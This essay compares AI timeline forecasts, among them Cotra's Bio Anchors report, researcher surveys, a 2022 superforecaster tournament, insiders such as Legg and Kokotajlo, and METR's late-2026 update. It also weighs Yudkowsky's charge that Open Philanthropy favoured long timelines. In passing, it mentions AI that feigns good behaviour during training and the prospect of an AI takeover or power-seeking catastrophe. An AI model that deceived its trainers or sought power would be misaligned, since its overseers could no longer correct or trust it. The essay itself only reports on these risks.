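Even so, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave higher near-term odds than Cotra's model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. In Cotra's model, the chance of affordable training by 2028 was 5%. The researchers had three more years of evidence, but their milestone also required machines to beat people at physical work.

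It is hard to know how seriously to take any of these dates, because they depend so heavily on how the questions are worded. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the 2023 medians for these two milestones are 69 years apart, more than three times the gap between Cotra's 2050 and the early 2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be over-represented in such surveys.

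Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines how AI Impacts turned the answers into a single curve. Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Fitting a distribution to those points and then combining the distributions of people who disagree both require judgement. His own analysis of the 2023 data gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Cotra's model reaches 20% around 2037 and 78% in 2100. The late probabilities are almost the same, but Cotra's model makes early arrival considerably more likely, and the early part of the curve mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

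AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results of the most recent survey, from December 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the survey's forecasts has already proved far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November.

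### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be compared more directly with Bio Anchors because some of its questions match inputs to the model. Its 169 forecasters included 80 superforecasters, whose track records came mainly from shorter-range questions, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They worked partly in teams and wrote down their reasons. The tournament began in June 2022, and the forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

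In one question, forecasters estimated how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' medians are usually given as $35 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2030. Hadshar quotes a team's median of $25 million for 2024, which is consistent with these figures. Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025, and her growth rate implies $4–6 billion for 2030.

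GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million. Cotra's figure was about two and a half times too high, and the superforecasters' figure of $35 million was about eleven times too low. GPT-4.5 also cost four times what the superforecasters expected for 2030. At their doubling time of 8.4 years, $35 million would have grown to only about $300 million by the middle of the century, an amount developers passed 25 years before then.

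The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra, a deadline a year closer, and access to her argument. One team described a split between members who took current project costs and applied a modest multiplier and members who followed Cotra in expecting rapid growth. The team's median came from the cautious side. Participants gave sensible reasons for caution:

- The cost of the largest published runs seemed to have been stuck around $10 million for several years.
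- Technology companies were cutting budgets as interest rates rose, and some forecasters doubted that bigger models would ever earn back their cost.
- DeepMind's Chinchilla study suggested that developers had been making models too large for the available text. One team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla itself.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms might let developers improve their models without spending more.

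The last argument depends on efficiency gains replacing spending. In practice, developers used the gains and also raised their budgets, as Cotra had assumed they would.

To forecast computing prices, many participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question, and some predicted higher prices for 2024 than those already available in 2022. In one team, five of eight forecasters had used faulty data. Cotra had also started from a price that was too high, but she corrected it publicly in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Hadshar remarks on how quickly the tournament's forecasts went wrong, even though participants made them later than Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

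The superforecasters' median forecast for algorithmic progress, Cotra's worst input, was closer to what happened than hers. It implied faster progress, mainly because they extrapolated the improvement in image classifiers while she deliberately assumed a slower rate. Some superforecasters also had doubts about the trend, and one team thought the lack of entries on the public leaderboard for efficient training might mean researchers had lost interest.

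When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, their errors in spending and prices outweighed their better estimate of algorithms. Their inputs cut the probability that the training computation would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and gave probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. On the logarithmic score, Cotra's version would do 1.2 bits better if the computation is affordable by 2050 and about 0.6 bits worse if it isn't.

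This calculation probably makes the superforecasters look more bullish than they were, because it uses Cotra's anchors. Hadshar notes that their overall timelines were longer. In the main part of the tournament, their median probability of economic growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, while the experts' was 19%. Growth at that rate would still fall short of Cotra's standard. The economy has not accelerated since 2022, so events have not refuted the 2.75%. A superforecaster could have been wrong about every training budget and still be right about growth.

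### Results since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects regular forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and belongs to the panel, compared some of its forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less.

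AI progress passed several forecasts well ahead of schedule. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of the year, but models reached it in April. On FrontierMath, Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. The panel did better on the economy, where most members correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

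These are few questions from a period of unusually fast progress, and Todd had publicly argued for short timelines. But they fit the same pattern as the 2022 spending forecast, in which people with excellent records on ordinary world events assumed that a steep trend would soon flatten. That assumption serves forecasters well on most subjects, but Cotra had looked at what companies could afford and so had a specific reason to expect the spending trend to continue.

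Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026. Cotra had given the same date in 2020. The panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is roughly the ability Cotra had in mind for her "virtual human", though the panel set a higher standard of work and left out some tasks. By 2026, Cotra expected an even more capable system in the early 2030s. The panel answered before AI's mathematical results of the autumn, and some members may since have changed their minds.

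Nobody can yet show that either 2050 forecast is wrong. On the questions resolved so far, the report was clearly more accurate than the superforecasters about spending and less accurate about algorithms. It has a smaller advantage over the surveyed researchers, mostly because it gave more probability to early dates and Cotra revised it sooner. The late-2020 Metaculus median is the only prominent public forecast that looks better than the report today, but it concerned an easier milestone. Cotra also spent more than a year on a question that survey respondents answered in a few minutes. Her advantage over them is therefore good evidence that studying budgets and chips in detail helped, but weaker evidence that the AI risk community had special insight into when AI would arrive.

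## Comparison with lab insiders and individual researchers

Medians from surveys and tournaments don't show the earliest forecasts. Well before 2020, a few individuals expected human-level AI by about 2030, and some of them worked at AI labs then or later. If they had good reasons, the AI risk community had a better guide available than Cotra's report.

### Shane Legg's date

Legg published a probability distribution for "roughly human level AGI" in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), at the end of the year before he co-founded DeepMind. Its most likely year was 2025, its mean was 2028, and its 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for ten years. In December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, adding that it assumed no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

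Legg argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020, which left the question of whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought neuroscience would provide hints, since the brain seemed to use a kind of reinforcement learning that machines could copy. The work of the cortex was harder to explain, but he guessed that neural networks and related methods could do the same work within ten years.

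His guess about neural networks looks good, but his view of computing power looks worse. This is because a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about three years at 10^18 FLOP per second, even at full efficiency, although AI training can shorten this somewhat by using faster, less precise arithmetic. Cotra treated computation as the bottleneck, which has proved more accurate.

In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could put 90% of his probability within 18 years when people with similar knowledge disagreed so widely. He cited Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who thought Legg was badly wrong. Legg answered that the few people he had asked who followed the same subjects gave similar dates, though he admitted that selection bias was quite likely.

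A range that narrow is risky. If the range leaves 5% on each side, Legg gave human-level AGI a 95% chance by 2036, while Cotra gave transformative AI 15%. Treating the two milestones as one, we would score Legg 2.7 bits ahead if it arrives by then and Cotra 4.1 bits ahead if it doesn't. Legg therefore has the better expected score only if the reader now puts the chance of arrival by 2036 above 61%. This comparison favors Legg, because human-level AGI is probably the easier milestone and Cotra would presumably have given it more than 15%.

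Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would include feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later, so as late as about 2034. The 2028 date he has defended since 1999 now applies to minimal AGI.

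Other insiders left far fewer forecasts from before ChatGPT that can be scored. In 2016 Karnofsky listed Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, among the three technical advisers he had spoken to most about AI. Amodei therefore probably influenced Open Philanthropy's figure of at least 10% within twenty years, but his own figure is unknown. One participant in a 2025 discussion recalled hearing that Amodei had once predicted AGI by 2024, but could find no source. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was an early believer in scaling up neural networks, but that belief doesn't specify a probability for any date.

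### Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Daniel Kokotajlo says he got a median of "something like" 2030 from Cotra's own model by changing each input in her spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate. He did this at the time but described it from memory years later.

This account is plausible, but Kokotajlo must have changed Cotra's settings a lot, since even her aggressive ones gave 2040. At her rate of algorithmic progress, the short-horizon requirement would have fallen to about 10^30 FLOP by 2030, still 100 times what a developer could afford on her other inputs. Kokotajlo therefore needed faster trends or a smaller model as well as short horizons.

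Another participant in that exchange asked Kokotajlo why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that his intuition came before the inputs. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Either way, he and Cotra used the same framework, so his advantage over her came from his judgement of the inputs.

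*What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, is better evidence of his foresight. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical forecasts held up and that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo described language models becoming chatbots, then reasoning by writing notes to themselves, then acting as agents. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cotra's inputs imply about 8 × 10^25 for that year. They expected developers to use similar amounts of computation, but he better predicted what the resulting models would be able to do.

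Yudkowsky, who rejected Cotra's method altogether, has avoided publishing a timeline but has twice implied one. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here", and wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would start in September 2028. Neither works well as a forecast. One critic called them joking predictions, and the bet requires extinction, not just AGI, so someone could be right about AGI before 2030 and still lose.

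Before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, gave 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which puts Yudkowsky ahead by one bit. The lead is small and comes from a single question, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

Christiano now expects very fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

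### Short-range claims by company leaders

After ChatGPT, prominent people in the industry made more claims that outsiders could check, usually about the next year or two. Two posts on the small website Intelligibberish, *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) and *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), collect several of the claims in the table.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | In two or three years, a model could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Probably on time, at least in text |
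| Elon Musk, May 2024 | AGI "next year" | 2025 ended without it |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Coding agents took off in December 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents need another decade to work | He reversed himself two months later |

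Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Musk's claim doesn't fit this rule, but Amodei's claim about code does if we treat Anthropic as representative of the whole industry, since it came true there about 18 months after he made it.

Retelling can also make a forecast look worse than it was. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* wrote that Amodei had promised something that sounded a lot like AGI within two or three years. Amodei had actually described how a model would come across in conversation, which is a much lower standard than doing a person's job.

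Karpathy, a well-known programmer and founding member of OpenAI, made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI agents. 80,000 Hours notes that he called agents "slop" in October 2025, but wrote that December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Anthropic's early-2027 forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from an essay by Amodei and means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks at a time. Its developer could also run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

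In late 2025 Redwood Research turned this into a test. The forecast clearly fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of the following:

- run AI research with almost no human help
- do nearly all the remote research work of a typical company in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs

Redwood gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027 and interpreted Anthropic's wording as about a 50% chance. With these probabilities, Redwood's log score would beat Anthropic's by 0.9 bits if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, and Anthropic's would beat Redwood's by 3.1 bits if it does.

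Redwood doubted Anthropic's date mainly because the measured trends were too slow to meet it. METR's data pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, or three hours at 80% reliability, while Anthropic's date seemed to require full automation of research engineering by then. A breakthrough might have sped up progress enough, but Redwood thought breakthroughs that large came roughly once a decade. It had more sympathy for a cruder argument, that coding agents had gone from almost useless to decent in 18 months and might need only another 18 to automate research engineering fully.

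The trend then sped up, and models passed the three-hour mark eight months early. Redwood Research later raised its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In hindsight the 6% was probably too low, but full automation by early 2027 is still unlikely if its probability by the end of 2028 is under 30%.

### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps run, had also expected a longer wait than some company researchers. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That year was close to the authors' most likely date, but their medians were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In August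 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and a little more confidence in them.

Less than three months later, METR changed its mind after spending 11 weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out the main estimate. On an index of benchmark results, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15, so progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

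Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

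| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic has reported | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. METR's own estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed difficulty of the benchmarks. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but its evidence is not in the public report. If the February or July date is right, Anthropic could still pass Redwood's test with little time to spare.

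Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction, but he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

Other internal data suggest the opposite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the lengths of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a lag of 20 months if task length doubles every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly than that, which would make the lag longer.

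Insiders disagree as well. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself by orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's timeline has also shortened considerably, since his 2023 median for remote work alone was about 2063. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, falls between Erdil and Kokotajlo. He thinks AI may surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

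### Who looked reliable in 2020

Choosing Legg or Kokotajlo after seeing what happened creates a selection problem. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes Legg's date of 2028 alongside Hans Moravec's early dates, Marcus Hutter's estimate of not much later than the 2030s, and David Chalmers's guess that human-level AI would more likely than not come this century. If 20 forecasters each picked a year at random from the next hundred, the chance that at least one would land in any given five-year window is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A single early date that turns out to be right is therefore weak evidence of skill.

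A funder in 2020 had to judge these people on what they had got right by then. Moravec's date of 2010 had passed, and Yudkowsky's early date of 2020 nearly had. In 2011 Legg had made an interim forecast that a funder could check. He predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learnt basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do most of this, but no single system did it all. Kokotajlo had not yet written his scenario. None of these people had a record that clearly justified preferring their date to Cotra's.

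A funder could still have given forecasts like Legg's some weight. Weighting Cotra's forecast at 80% and Legg's at 20% raises the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 31%, close to Cotra's 2022 estimate of 35%. But any sufficiently confident forecaster could move the average in this way, including one with no good reasons. Shulman's question about Legg's 90% range therefore matters more than it may have seemed to in 2009.

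Kokotajlo's scenario suffers less from this problem than a single date would, because it contains many claims and he is unlikely to have got most of the technical ones right by luck. It also helps to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, does this by collecting dated claims such as Amodei's about code. No comparable list of insiders' probabilities exists for 2020. Legg said in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers because they feared colleagues would call them cranks. Some of them may have had good forecasts that nobody can now score.

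### Inside knowledge and incentives

Company leaders see models months before the public does, but they also gain from promising rapid progress, which attracts investors and staff. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that these incentives make the leaders' predicted dates weak evidence, and prefers surveys of outside experts and superforecasters. On recent evidence, that preference is mistaken, at least for the near future, because those groups underestimated progress by more than the leaders overestimated it.

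In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project gave only modest weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research sooner than it did, because many of their colleagues disagreed. But it pointed out that if nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a fairly good reason to think it wouldn't happen. METR's findings in November suggest that the project should have given those researchers more weight.

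This advantage probably shrinks as forecasts get longer, because an insider's private information is mostly about models already in training. Under Todd's rule, a promise can take up to three times as long as stated, so the uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast was for early 2027, about two years away. The rule extends that range to early 2031, which is about when Cotra expects top-expert-dominating AI. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long, let alone on the thirty years that Cotra's median covered.

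The best early forecasts in this comparison relied little on inside knowledge. Legg was a neuroscience researcher when he published his distribution, and Kokotajlo wrote his scenario before he worked at OpenAI, so neither yet had access to a lab's private results or a lab product to promote.

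## Whether the report spoke for the AI risk community

Cotra's median is weak evidence about the AI risk community's foresight if most of the community expected AI much sooner than she did. In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted his charge against Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong and asked insiders to refute it. People who had been around at the time of the report then argued about whether most of the community had expected AI sooner.

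### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, effective altruism in general and "Oxford EA" in particular of letting bad estimates control funding and promoting them over better ones. He used "Oxford EA" to mean longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) such as the philosopher William MacAskill. He wrote that their position on AI timelines seemed to centre on Cotra's report as late as 2020, and that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later than she did.

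Yudkowsky's other example was a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He thinks Carlsmith got this low figure by splitting the catastrophe into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Six stages at 60% each give less than 5%, while six at 80% give 26%, so a little too much doubt at every stage makes the final estimate much too low.

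Yudkowsky has a stake in the dispute because he co-founded MIRI, which sought money from Open Philanthropy. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organization's view, and that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence from before ChatGPT, either that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger had held real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level staff, or invitations for dissenters to give talks. He explained that he set the cutoff because ChatGPT changed which opinions lowered people's status, and he suspects that Open Philanthropy's beliefs had always followed the approval of people it cared about.

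These terms are strict, but an organisation can easily tolerate dissent without acting on it. It can also act on a possibility that few of its staff consider likely, so what people believed, published and funded should be considered separately.

### What people believed in private

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017. Well-known members of the institute's staff each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI by any given year, without seeing anyone else's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their median is 2034, which was also Ord's own date, and leaving out any one person doesn't change it. Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, did not take part.

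Six of the eight in the Oxford group gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035, so the group's average was at least 37.5%, even if the other two gave it no chance. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036. If the two milestones were the same, the Oxford average would score at least 1.3 bits better than her forecast if the milestone is reached by 2036, and at least 0.4 bits worse if it isn't. AGI is probably the easier milestone, so the real disagreement was probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

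MacAskill remembers 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare". A couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing that AGI was five years away, and DeepMind's game-playing programs had frightened people. MacAskill wrote in Yudkowsky's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, then expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He added that his own views at the time had been wrong and that nobody should take them as representative of Oxford.

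On LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a similar account of Open Philanthropy's staff. He said many of them had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that he had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time. But he had also found many opinions from Oxford silly and frustrating, so he was not defending everyone Yudkowsky had accused.

Ord's exercise is the best evidence in the exchange because he read the dates off curves that people had drawn eight years earlier. It seriously weakens the claim about Oxford's timelines. It is less useful against the claim about Oxford's estimates of danger, since Ord's published estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, exactly Yudkowsky's threshold. The Oxford institute also did not control Open Philanthropy's money.

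### What Open Philanthropy published

Yudkowsky's claim is better supported where it concerns publications. Cotra had warned that her draft did not yet reflect an institutional view, though she later mentioned that she posted it after an internal review. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's charge but accepted his description of Open Philanthropy's position. The researcher wrote that if one had to assign beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin.

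The same researcher compared the foundation's reports on timelines. A report by Davidson that estimated the chance of AGI mainly from how long people had been trying to build it gave significantly later dates than Cotra's. Davidson then wrote Takeoff Speeds, which gave significantly earlier dates than Cotra's but came out two months after ChatGPT. On this account, none of the reports published before ChatGPT had a median timeline much shorter than 30 years.

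Karnofsky's own timelines also fit the charge. In November 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, ten years later than Cotra's median. In Yudkowsky's LessWrong thread he confirmed that this had broadly been his view for several years. So the head of the organisation did disagree with Cotra in the direction Yudkowsky remembered. Karnofsky said in his defence that he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific statements that now look more accurate. Many people had been confident in later dates, and some who gave earlier dates had been too confident in them. He credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth in an earlier exchange.

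There is a good argument that Open Philanthropy did not deliberately hold back Davidson's report until short timelines became respectable. Someone who worked on the engineering for the report said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, testing the model and responding to feedback, and had an almost final version well before ChatGPT came out. The former Berkeley researcher added that a dysfunctional bureaucracy could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and polished a long report in two months. The engineering account also confirms that the public could not read the faster model while it might have corrected the slower one.

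Two documents from August 2022 are harder to reconcile with the charge. Cotra's update moved her median to 2040, only 18 years away. It might not count under Yudkowsky's terms because it was a personal post, but Cotra wrote the report he was attacking. In the other document, a LessWrong post, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that this was no help on a sinking ship. Even so, the foundation's co-head had said publicly, before ChatGPT, that the risk was probably not below 10%.

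### How timelines affected grants

Shlegeris argued that the foundation's median was a poor guide to its spending. Many staff thought that money could do more good if AI came early or was hard to control, so they chose projects for those cases. He thought most of the foundation's AI safety funding went to such projects, though he wasn't sure how to measure it. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that the chance of AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving the cause such a high priority.

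Suppose a grant does ten units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and one unit otherwise. At Cotra's 15% probability of arrival by 2036, early arrival contributes 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 units of expected good, and later arrival contributes 0.85. Nearly two thirds of the grant's expected value comes from a case the funder considers unlikely. Such a funder would pick much the same AI projects whether its median forecast was 2050 or 2036.

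However, if the funder had raised the probability of early arrival from 15% to 50%, it should have increased the total AI budget considerably at the expense of other causes, because the same grant would have been worth 5.5 units instead of 2.35. Cotra had made the same point, though by 2022 the foundation had limited capacity to assess grants. The former Berkeley researcher also could not recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to use money to persuade the public that AI was close.

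Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but does not need a full probability distribution over its future price. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some wanted the foundation to fund anything that could plausibly absorb money. Karnofsky's defence of his own decisions is reasonable, but it is not an independent assessment.

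Grantees gave conflicting accounts of what Open Philanthropy told them. Yudkowsky remembers hearing that MIRI should address Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises. The former Berkeley researcher remembers asking someone at the foundation about a belief and getting no answer, because the foundation did not want grantees fitting their work to its opinions. Both memories could be accurate, since employees may have behaved differently.

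Another commenter pointed to a grant that MIRI did receive. They said Open Philanthropy's write-up gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and that the foundation chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility. If this account is right, concern about reputation cost MIRI up to $1 million. That would support Yudkowsky's suspicion that the foundation cared too much about approval, but it isn't evidence that the 2050 median decided the grant.

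Judging by the replies, the foundation probably didn't fund AI safety as though nothing would happen for 30 years. The replies don't show who controlled particular grants or what those people believed, which was the evidence Yudkowsky had asked for. By the time Shlegeris asked whether his claims would change Yudkowsky's mind, the discussion had moved on to whether the foundation's involvement had done more good than harm.

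### The critique contest

Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy held a contest for critiques of its views on AI and predictably gave all the money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. This is the easiest of his claims to check. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners chosen from 135 submissions.

| Claim or subject of the winning entry | Topic | Prize |
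|---|---|---|
| Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years | Timelines | $50,000 |
| Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment | Risk | $50,000 |
| AI that feigns good behaviour in training is less than 1% likely by default | Risk | $37,500 |
| Estimates of AI catastrophe and takeover based on comparable past events | Risk | $37,500 |
| Training AI to imitate people is probably safe | Risk | $25,000 |
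| Uncertainty about the inputs to AI risk forecasts | Risk | $25,000 |

Yudkowsky is right about the direction. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results for Open Philanthropy, agreed in a comment that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation was. The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the tournament the best recent challenge to the foundation's AI worldview. The superforecasters who took part expected slow progress, so this prize fits the same pattern. But only one of the six winning contest entries was mainly about timelines.

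Schukraft said this was unsurprising because the judges wanted the best challenges to the foundation's own view. An organisation more alarmed than most of the world will hear most of its challenges from people who are less alarmed. But people who are more alarmed can challenge it too, as Yudkowsky's work shows, so the explanation depends on what people submitted. If half the entries had argued for more alarm and the judges had been impartial, all six winners would have argued for less alarm about one time in 64. If only a fifth had argued for more alarm, it would have happened about a quarter of the time. Without a breakdown of the 135 entries, nobody can tell whether the judges were biased or most entries simply argued for less alarm.

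The contest also falls mostly outside Yudkowsky's time limit. Its rules, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, required entries to be first published between September 23, 2022 and May 31, 2023 (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). ChatGPT came out ten weeks into that period. The contest succeeded a much larger one by the Future Fund, a foundation that had since collapsed, and Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped its smaller prizes would encourage people to publish work they had already started. Schukraft said the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much and that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The prizes gave publicity to the less alarmed side, but they are poor evidence of what determined grants in 2020.

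Yudkowsky extended this argument to forecasters, suggesting that they too had worked out what the foundation wanted to hear. He said superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but a commenter who checked the 2022 tournament found that they had given at least 5%. Schukraft notes that Open Philanthropy did not fund that tournament, although it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. The forecasters also expected far slower progress than the foundation did, which counts against the idea that they were trying to please it. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation secretly welcomed forecasts less alarming than its own, but he conceded that the forecasters might just have been bad at predicting AI.

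### Private forecasts and public credit

Much of this history comes from people describing, years later, beliefs that now look better or worse than they did at the time. Karnofsky's account of his planning exercises, MacAskill's impressions and Yudkowsky's account of his conversation with the foundation's staff are all recollections, and each of them has a reason to remember events favourably. Ord worked from records, but the ones that surfaced may not be representative, because someone whose colleagues had chosen 2070 in 2017 would have had less reason to mention it in 2025.

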